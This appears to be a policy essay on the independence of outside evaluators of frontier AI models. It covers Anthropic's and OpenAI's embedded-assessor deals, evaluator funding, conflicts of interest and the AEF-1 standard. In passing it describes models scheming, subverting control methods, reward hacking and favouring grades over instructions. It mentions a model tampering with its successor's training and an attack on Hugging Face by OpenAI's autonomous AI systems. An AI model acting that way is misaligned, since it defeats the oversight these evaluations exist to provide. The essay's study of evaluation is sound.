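Anthropic was open about the payment. It said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. It also presented Accenture's work with business customers as a qualification for the job, because knowing how companies use AI would help Accenture evaluate it. That work also creates a conflict of interest. If Accenture finds a serious fault in Claude, it may have to explain to its clients why it uses or recommends the product.

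Accenture's size gives it some advantages over METR. It could easily survive losing Anthropic's fees, and a scandal over a dishonest evaluation could lose it business everywhere, as DeAngelo argued of large audit firms. It is also an important customer of Anthropic, which would be reluctant to offend it. But as with the local audit offices that Reynolds and Francis studied, Anthropic may matter much more to Faculty than to Accenture as a whole.

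Four weeks later, Anthropic published a rule that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture could meet it, since a company can take a fee without depending on it. METR takes no fee, but it depends on Anthropic for access that it cannot buy elsewhere. Both could meet a rule that covers only financial dependence, while one that covers only payment would favour METR.

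Readers will need the same details to judge Accenture's evaluation of a frontier model as they would for an unknown firm's, because Accenture built its reputation mostly on consulting, even though its name will reassure many people who have never heard of METR. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR's November reports at least show what one evaluator did with its access and what it was not allowed to publish. Accenture's first reports will be easier to judge if they disclose the same information, along with the fee and the number of Claude Code licences that Accenture buys.

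## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's pledge with a similar one, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls embedded assessors. The agreements give them much less access than Altman promised. But Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms, so outsiders can see fairly precisely what OpenAI agreed to.

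### Four assignments

Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for what Apollo calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will test:

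- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, records from its monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the other three.

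The third claim is particularly hard to establish because no sample of transcripts can rule out a counterexample. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Reviewing only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged would not reveal attempts that the monitors missed.

METR's first assignment addresses that gap, though in training rather than in internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That includes any misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample the model at different points in the run and read transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed that METR will assess the monitors themselves.

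Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December studying how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in a task to get a high score. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). Transluce will also see selected tests, a large number of old transcripts and some of OpenAI's written safety arguments. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

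Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for this work, although Goodfire will publish some findings during the collaboration.

Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR takes no money from AI companies. Since OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, Apollo and Goodfire should disclose in their reports whether they took any.

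### Who sets the questions

OpenAI chose the four organisations and set the limits of each assignment, but it did not write all the questions. Six weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out almost the same four claims as ones every developer must be able to make. OpenAI largely adopted Apollo's test, which is a good sign.

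METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more, but only within the one training run that OpenAI selected. That run is the largest, so it is a sensible place to look, but METR would miss a fault that appeared only in a smaller one. Transluce starts from OpenAI's existing tests, so its work is mostly a check on OpenAI's framework. It may also use some of its own tools, and it can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

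Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on joint tests of training methods that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming. If those methods went into the models that Apollo now examines, Apollo will partly be judging techniques it has already helped to study. But their joint work also produced some unflattering results. It showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour whatever earns a good grade over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

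OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but the approval gives OpenAI some say over who examines it.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. People do move between these organisations. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo in 2023, later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, close to the subject Apollo is now assessing there. Nothing suggests he did anything improper, but an assessor who hopes for a similar job has a reason to be agreeable. A cooling-off period weakens that reason only if it is long enough to make the job uncertain. It also needs to rule out job talks during the assessment.

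### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI may read it in advance and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". The last category covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is given access to. Charnock and colleagues would limit redaction to sensitive information, which is narrower.

Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful but hard to enforce. If Apollo found that a monitor missed a fifth of simulated attacks, the figure would embarrass OpenAI and would also help a real attacker. OpenAI could truthfully cite the security risk when asking Apollo to remove it.

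Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 contained a similar restriction, but it depended on whether the model was public when the results were published. If the new agreement works the same way, Transluce could publish the results only after OpenAI released the model, if it ever did.

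This restriction may well cover the most important results. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see them.

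*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before anyone publishes them. Delaying publication has long been normal in computer security, because attackers can use news of an unrepaired flaw. The delay also means that the public may learn of a problem too late to influence a decision about the model.

The most unusual restriction is that Apollo can't publish information it learned by talking to OpenAI's employees unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true.

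Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend during training. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it could check them for the gap. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what happened. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it presumably could not publish what the engineer had said.

There is a decent case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken or speak loosely, and a company can less easily back away from a formal statement than from a casual remark. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the arrangement as a way for assessors to get official statements about things they had learned informally. But some important facts are never written down. Logs may show that a team dropped a test, but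 they will rarely show that two people objected or that the team was trying to meet a launch date. On such matters, OpenAI can effectively decide what Apollo may report.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if necessary to the Committee directly. This is better than having no appeal, but every step is within OpenAI or the foundation above it, and no outside arbitrator can order OpenAI to withdraw a redaction.

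### What readers gain from meta-transparency

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has much the same right. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions, and will describe its working conditions in the terms of AEF-1. This is progress, because OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts had made the contract terms themselves confidential.

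This information lets a reader tell whether an assessor looked for a problem and found nothing, or was not allowed to look. OpenAI also has more reason to grant a request if it knows the assessor will disclose a refusal.

But a reader who knows how many records are missing still doesn't know what they contain. Suppose OpenAI holds ten sets of records, and one contains evidence of a serious failure. An assessor asks for all ten and gets seven. If OpenAI's refusals have nothing to do with what the records contain, the assessor has a 70% chance of seeing the evidence. If OpenAI withholds that set because of the failure, the chance is zero. In both cases, an honest assessor would report that OpenAI had refused three of ten requests.

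An assessor also can't report a refusal unless it knew what to ask for. In the example, the assessor knew there were ten sets of records because someone had told it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a related point to NPR about interviewing employees: "They tell you what you're missing." Restrictions on conversations therefore also make meta-transparency less useful, because the assessor won't know about some of the gaps it is supposed to describe.

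### Goodfire: evaluator or contractor?

Goodfire has ties to two of the developers it might be asked to judge. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire rejected the idea because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

It isn't clear which way these ties would push Goodfire's findings. One of its investors competes with OpenAI and could gain from bad news about it. But OpenAI has reportedly shown that it might pay a very large sum for Goodfire, so Goodfire's owners could also gain from staying on good terms with it. Their turning down $5 billion is some evidence that money is not their only motive. Both ties would still trouble an informed outsider, and the usual rules do not handle the investor's stake well. Anthropic's rule, for example, stops evaluators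 from owning shares in the company they evaluate, but here a developer owns shares in a company that evaluates its competitor.

One can reasonably argue that the work is an evaluation. Goodfire brings outside specialists and its own methods. It examines a model's internal workings, which could reveal a problem even in a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Goodfire will look at models during training, when OpenAI can still correct them, and it has promised to publish.

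The argument for calling Goodfire's assignment contract work is stronger. Debugging a training run is part of building a model. OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make improvements, and a good result would advertise Goodfire's software. In 2025, OpenAI defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm its safety claims or provide more evidence about them. Apollo has four such claims to test, any of which could be false, but OpenAI's description of Goodfire's assignment contains no comparable claim. If Goodfire found something alarming, OpenAI's researchers could treat it as just a fault to fix.

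Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. That seems right. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms this is supplementation, so only three of the four outside organisations in this programme are checking OpenAI's claims. Goodfire could change that by publishing its methods and all its findings, including unfavourable ones.

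### The pledge and the pilot

A week after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter describes what credible access would involve, so it is a convenient standard for judging the pilot.

| Condition in the letter | Terms of OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of the developer's highly privileged employees | Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's |
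| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance |
| Redaction for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
| Public release of findings and evidence | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
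| Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce can approach a board committee directly and will give it the unredacted findings |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities |

OpenAI meets the last two conditions reasonably well and falls short on the others.

The evaluators had asked for more. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has. The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that without the necessary access and resources, such evaluations "may not amount to much". By mid-November both organisations had accepted less. They were probably right to accept, since the alternative may have been no access at all, but their decision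 shows how little bargaining power they have. Transluce deserves credit for stating plainly that it did not get what Altman had promised.

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations without being forced to, but he concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign of retreat and hoped he was wrong.

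Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

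Some of this is persuasive. "Employee-like" was always vague, since few employees of a large company can see everything, and an outsider who reads Slack will come across personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety. Starting small is also a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Altman made the promise without them and the Forum's letter had supplied a usable draft two months before the announcement. Another problem is that Ahmad's argument leaves OpenAI to decide which information matters for assessing its own claims. An employee with ordinary access could come across something that OpenAI had not thought relevant.

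### The dismissed researchers

How much the assessors learn will also depend on whether OpenAI's staff feel safe talking to them. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, the former Apollo researcher. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous AI systems. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

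OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October, it added that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

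Korbak, by contrast, said OpenAI had told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking information to The Information about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They argued that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. According to the letter, Wang had been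 given access to an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear at the time, as OpenAI has said, or were changing, as the researchers describe. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the policies or the findings of its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in defending their own account. The three cases may also differ, since Wang's has no apparent connection with METR. But even by OpenAI's account, the company dismissed the person whose job was to talk to its outside investigator, and gave no public explanation from which his colleagues could learn what to avoid.

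In their letter, the three worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much more limited access. OpenAI kept METR, including it among the assessors it announced about six weeks later. OpenAI offered narrower access than Altman had promised, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the reason.

The dismissals make Apollo's restrictions on conversations more worrying. An employee who isn't on the approved list can't properly discuss a concern about a model with Apollo unless OpenAI is told, and that employee knows what happened to Korbak. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The restriction may give some protection to employees on the list, because they have the company's explicit permission to talk.

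## Where evaluators' money comes from

METR and Transluce take no payment for their work inside OpenAI, so they need other funders to pay their staff. Some of those funders work for AI developers or own part of one.

### The map of funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is the broadest attempt to find out who pays evaluators. The researchers linked the 519 evaluations in the system cards they studied to the organisations behind them and to those organisations' funders. About 166 of the evaluations (32%) were not internal, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and a few receive money from a developer they help to evaluate.

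The funding comes mostly from a small set of charities, companies and governments. Some concentration would occur by chance. If twenty grants were assigned at random among ten funders, each would fund two on average, but the one with the most would probably fund at least four. Researchers therefore compared the actual distribution with what chance would produce, and found it significantly more concentrated.

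Chance does not explain the concentration of evaluators' funding, which is unsurprising because foundations choose their grantees deliberately. Few foundations take an interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and those few naturally support the same groups. The finding suggests that an evaluator who upset one funder would have few others to approach, but it does not show that concentration has affected anyone's results.

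The map of evaluators' funding includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. Suppose one foundation supports 30 of the 60 evaluations with known funders, and the funders of another 40 are unknown. The foundation's share appears to be 50%, but its share of all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so funding may be more or less concentrated than it looks. Pooled funds add to the uncertainty because they collect money from many donors and pass it on in the fund's name. METR's supporters include two such funds, run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and outsiders can't easily tell who paid into them.

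Charitable money also supports government testing, so a regulator that is entirely independent of developers can still depend on private donors for its tests. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used benchmarks it had funded when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Founders Pledge describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needs for enforcement.

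### Donations, fees and products

Transluce publishes the most exact figures on its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI another 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their own money, while the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may do paid evaluations if it discloses them, but it had done none by November 2026.

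This arrangement removes the most direct pressure, since no developer can withhold a fee and Transluce refuses any funding that comes with editorial control. But more than a third of its revenue came from people who work for companies it might evaluate and may well own shares in them. Donors at Anthropic, for example, could each decide to give elsewhere if they thought a report had treated the company unfairly, and that money could disappear without anyone organising a boycott.

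Transluce's donations create the opposite incentive in its current work at OpenAI. Its donors at Anthropic gave more than five times as much as those at OpenAI, and a damaging report on OpenAI would help Anthropic. The 38% may also understate the tie, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who resigned the month before and kept their shares would not count. Transluce has also begun to earn money. Its fundraising page put earned revenue at about 20% of its funding and described a plan to grow that revenue into a sustainable business.

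METR is stricter. It bans donations from frontier companies' employees, including grants that an employee steers from someone else's fund (*Why donate?*). In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes, was open to such donations if they made up less than half of METR's funding and none came from senior decision-makers. She also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

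The stricter rule costs METR potential donations. Barnes explained in the same post that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limits its hiring. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes Anthropic employees as one of the largest new sources of charitable money, and METR does not accept their donations.

The rule doesn't address METR's dependence on developers for access. It bars even small donations from Anthropic employees but allows large grants from charities backed by the company's investors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations for their support.

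Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, as in older inspection industries. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Fees are easy to see and disclose, and they make Apollo less reliant on charities, but they also leave it with the problem DeAngelo described for small firms.

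In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It raised money from venture investors and set up a product team. To protect its mission, it reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, was the first to take the seat.

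Apollo Research's product Watcher monitors AI agents that write code and can block them when they misbehave, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Income from Watcher could help Apollo survive the loss of an evaluation contract. However, a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents benefits when people fear them. Apollo also planned to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition Apollo would not meet if it had a large Watcher contract with OpenAI.

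Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, lists Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan in *The case for AGI safety products* as other companies that build comparable tools.

An evaluator can accept some of the industry's money without depending on it. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps revenue from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10% of the total, so it could keep operating if it lost all of that funding at once. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. Epoch AI discloses in *Support us* that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so its finances depend partly on how the industry performs. Transluce does not hold assets tied directly to the value of AI developers.

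### Bak-Coleman's argument

In late November 2026 the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman looked at the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and questioned whether any arrangement of this kind deserves the word "independent". The argument of Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities.
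2. Those charities fund the evaluators, and sometimes set them up.
3. Staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.
4. An evaluator is independent only if a reasonable outsider would see it as free from undue influence.

He ends by asking whether the public can trust such a structure, and leaves little doubt that he thinks it should not.

The first premise is true of some important donors, including Tallinn and Schmidt, but nobody has shown that it is true of all of them. METR's supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and METR earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Bak-Coleman expects to hear that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That reply has some force, because a donor who has given the shares away can no longer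 get richer from them. But the charity that now holds them can give away more if the company does well, so it has a financial interest in the company's success.

The second premise is also broadly right, but an investor's share of the funding shrinks with each intermediary. If an investor provides half of a charity's money, and the charity provides a fifth of an evaluator's budget, the investor indirectly provides 10% of that budget. This is much less than the 32% that Transluce received directly from Anthropic's employees. Bak-Coleman exempts a few of the Forum's members from the general pattern, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. His diagram of the network also needs some care, since he used AI extensively to make it and has asked readers to report errors.

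Staff movement is the best documented part of the argument. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. More troubling cases appear in a follow-up by Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*:

- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
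- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.
- Luke Hewitt had been a consultant to OpenAI and a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

Curi (2026) also reports, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. This is a fair answer about the investigation, but it does not address METR's current work at OpenAI, which began after he had joined the board.

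The usual defence, which Curi heard from AI companies and safety officials, is that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire a developer's former employees, who know where to look and may have left on bad terms as easily as good ones, but not to let someone assess a company while discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman's example of this comes from METR's own disclosures, and METR deserves credit for candour. But it had six people in Anthropic's offices, so it could presumably have asked that person to step aside.

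Bak-Coleman bases the fourth premise on the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". To show how such an outsider might react, he invites readers to imagine BP and Shell as the companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between them and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". He also points to an anti-smoking foundation that Philip Morris funded.

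These comparisons probably capture how many people would react. They are less useful for judging influence, because Philip Morris funded its foundation directly, whereas the evaluators' money mostly comes from AI developers' shareholders acting on their own. Several of those shareholders have also spent years warning the public about AI. An oil investor who funds climate campaigners would be a closer comparison, and it isn't obvious that those campaigners would be less critical of oil.

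The argument holds against particular arrangements but is too sweeping as a verdict on the whole group. A reasonable outsider would trust an assessor less if the assessor was negotiating for a job, and should at least want to know about Transluce's donors before reading a report on Anthropic. A grant from a foundation with some invested donors is much weaker grounds for objection if the evaluator has plenty of other support. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he then criticised for failing to catch many of these ties.

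### Which way the money might push

Much of the political criticism of evaluators concerns their beliefs. Some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI. While a financial conflict gives someone a reason to want a certain answer, a person with an ideological conflict may already believe that answer and will tend, in good faith, to interpret unclear evidence as supporting it.

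Some versions of the charge are stronger than others. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares evaluators to the "censorship industry" that the group campaigns against, and objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Her views on immigration have no bearing on how METR measures a model. A strong prior belief that AI will escape human control would matter more, especially in an assessment like the one METR made in November, where much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

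Donors who fear AI could favour alarming results through their choice of whom to fund, even if they never comment on a draft. Suppose ten capable groups apply for grants, and half expect to find serious dangers. If donors fund four of the worried groups and one of the others, 80% of the funded groups will have been worried from the start, even if all five report exactly what they find. An evaluator who concluded that a danger was negligible might also struggle to get a second grant to study it.

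Donors who hope to prevent a catastrophe have reason not to want exaggerated warnings. They need to know which dangers are real, and false alarms make people less likely to listen to later warnings. METR's conclusions do not look like those of an organisation paid to frighten people, since it agreed twice this year that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

Alarming results can suit developers as well. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence that a model can scheme or hack also advertises its capabilities, and that developers can promote such results through the access they grant and what they put in system cards. The press rewards drama too, and a model that deceives people 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so 50% of the time. A donor who both fears AI and owns shares in Anthropic might therefore have two reasons to welcome a frightening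 result, or might dread the regulation it could bring.

Leicht is more concerned that the same donors often support both evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Those groups are in effect lobbying for work for evaluators who share their donors. He would separate evaluators from policy groups by having stricter for-profit firms do the tests, while government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the business commission them.

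Critics who are worried about AI suspect that evaluators are biased in favor of AI companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that evaluations prevent harm only if someone must act on them, and no regulation requires this. It argues that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against such regulation. Evaluators who need a company to invite them back do have a reason not to propose that it shut down its project.

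No one has measured the net effect of these pressures. The studies of drug trials and of auditors in Gujarat concern payments from the party under examination, so they can't show how a donation from an investor's charity affects an evaluator's findings. The best test would copy Oostrom's method by comparing the findings of differently funded evaluators on the same model and question. Outside evaluations are still too few and too varied for such a comparison.

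Recusal is a reasonable remedy for a shareholding, but it can't remove beliefs, because anyone who knows enough to evaluate a frontier model has an opinion about AI. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them explain publicly where they disagree. That would help if the organisations start from different positions. Concentrated funding makes this less likely, and agreement between four evaluators is less reassuring if they share donors.

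### Who is left out

METR can refuse developers' money only because donors give it enough. A norm that evaluators should not take payment from developers favours groups that already have wealthy supporters, and most potential evaluators have none.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and who controlled the computers, data, funding and model access they needed. Where Africans led the design but others controlled the resources, the projects were at most partly independent. In only two projects did Africans both lead the design and control the resources, and reach a high level of independence: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which works on speech recognition, and SAfriSenti in South Africa, which studies how well models recognise sentiment in African languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge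 that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti were both inexpensive. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the study's computing, about 20 hours on high-end chips, and SAfriSenti used university hardware and volunteers. But none of the twelve projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release it.

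Several of the others relied on free credits from technology companies. The language benchmark IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources of computing. Another, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with credits from OpenAI, and some of its co-authors worked for a model provider. Adan and colleagues treat credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them, and a charitable grant as fully under the evaluator's control while it lasts. This somewhat overstates the control a grant gives, since an evaluator who wants to test next year's models will need another grant.

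More money would not solve the whole problem. A Spanish-led study tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, using a single consumer-grade graphics chip. The African co-authors got credit for collecting the images but had no role in the design or analysis.

The same division appears between governments. Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In the third, in July 2025, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any models. There is also no record that Canada ran models in any of the three tests, so poverty can't fully explain the division. Either country may have chosen its role. The institutes that led the tests also ran the models and built the scoring tools. In the July test, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had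 Kiswahili speakers who could spot the errors, but Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main analysis.

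## The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and its critics

On 3 December 2026 Bak-Coleman published his second article, about the conflicts of interest that evaluators can have under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Some of his objections are strong, but others describe problems that medicine, the source of most of his examples of better rules, has not really solved either.

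### What AEF-1 covers

The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The Forum released the first version on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The first author Kalkar and colleagues list for AEF-1 is Transluce's head of governance, and others work at METR and at SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk.

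Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own profession. They had good reason to, since they know from experience which terms developers resist. But they also had to decide how strict to be about the grants, friendships and job moves on which their own organisations rely, and Bak-Coleman finds the standard weakest on these ties.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. These concern who could influence the evaluator, what the evaluator could examine, and how much of this readers are told.

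An evaluation Transluce published in August 2026 shows why access matters to readers. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between AI models and users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people use their chatbots for support, which made the simulations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. Without that access, readers would have had little idea whether the results applied to the consumer apps. Readers also need to know about the access because the companies being evaluated helped supply the evidence.

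### The independence clauses

AEF-1 phrases its requirements as statements about a finished evaluation. Clause 2.2 reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer, so the clause rules out, for example, an evaluator that is the developer's subsidiary or whose board the developer appoints.

Control is a high threshold, though, and an evaluator that earned 15% of its income from one developer would probably pass, even if several people would lose their jobs without the contract. An evaluator that took no money but could not do its work without the developer's unreleased models would probably pass too. AEF-1 treats this kind of dependence as something to disclose.

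Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy that covers their independent evaluations. Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with this clause. Transluce discloses paid evaluations and requires developers to disclose them too, including when they submit the results to a regulator. This is a sensible addition, because a developer could otherwise quote a paid evaluation without mentioning the payment.

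A reader who knows only that an evaluator has a policy knows little about its funding, because published policies can differ widely. For example, Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees, while METR bans them.

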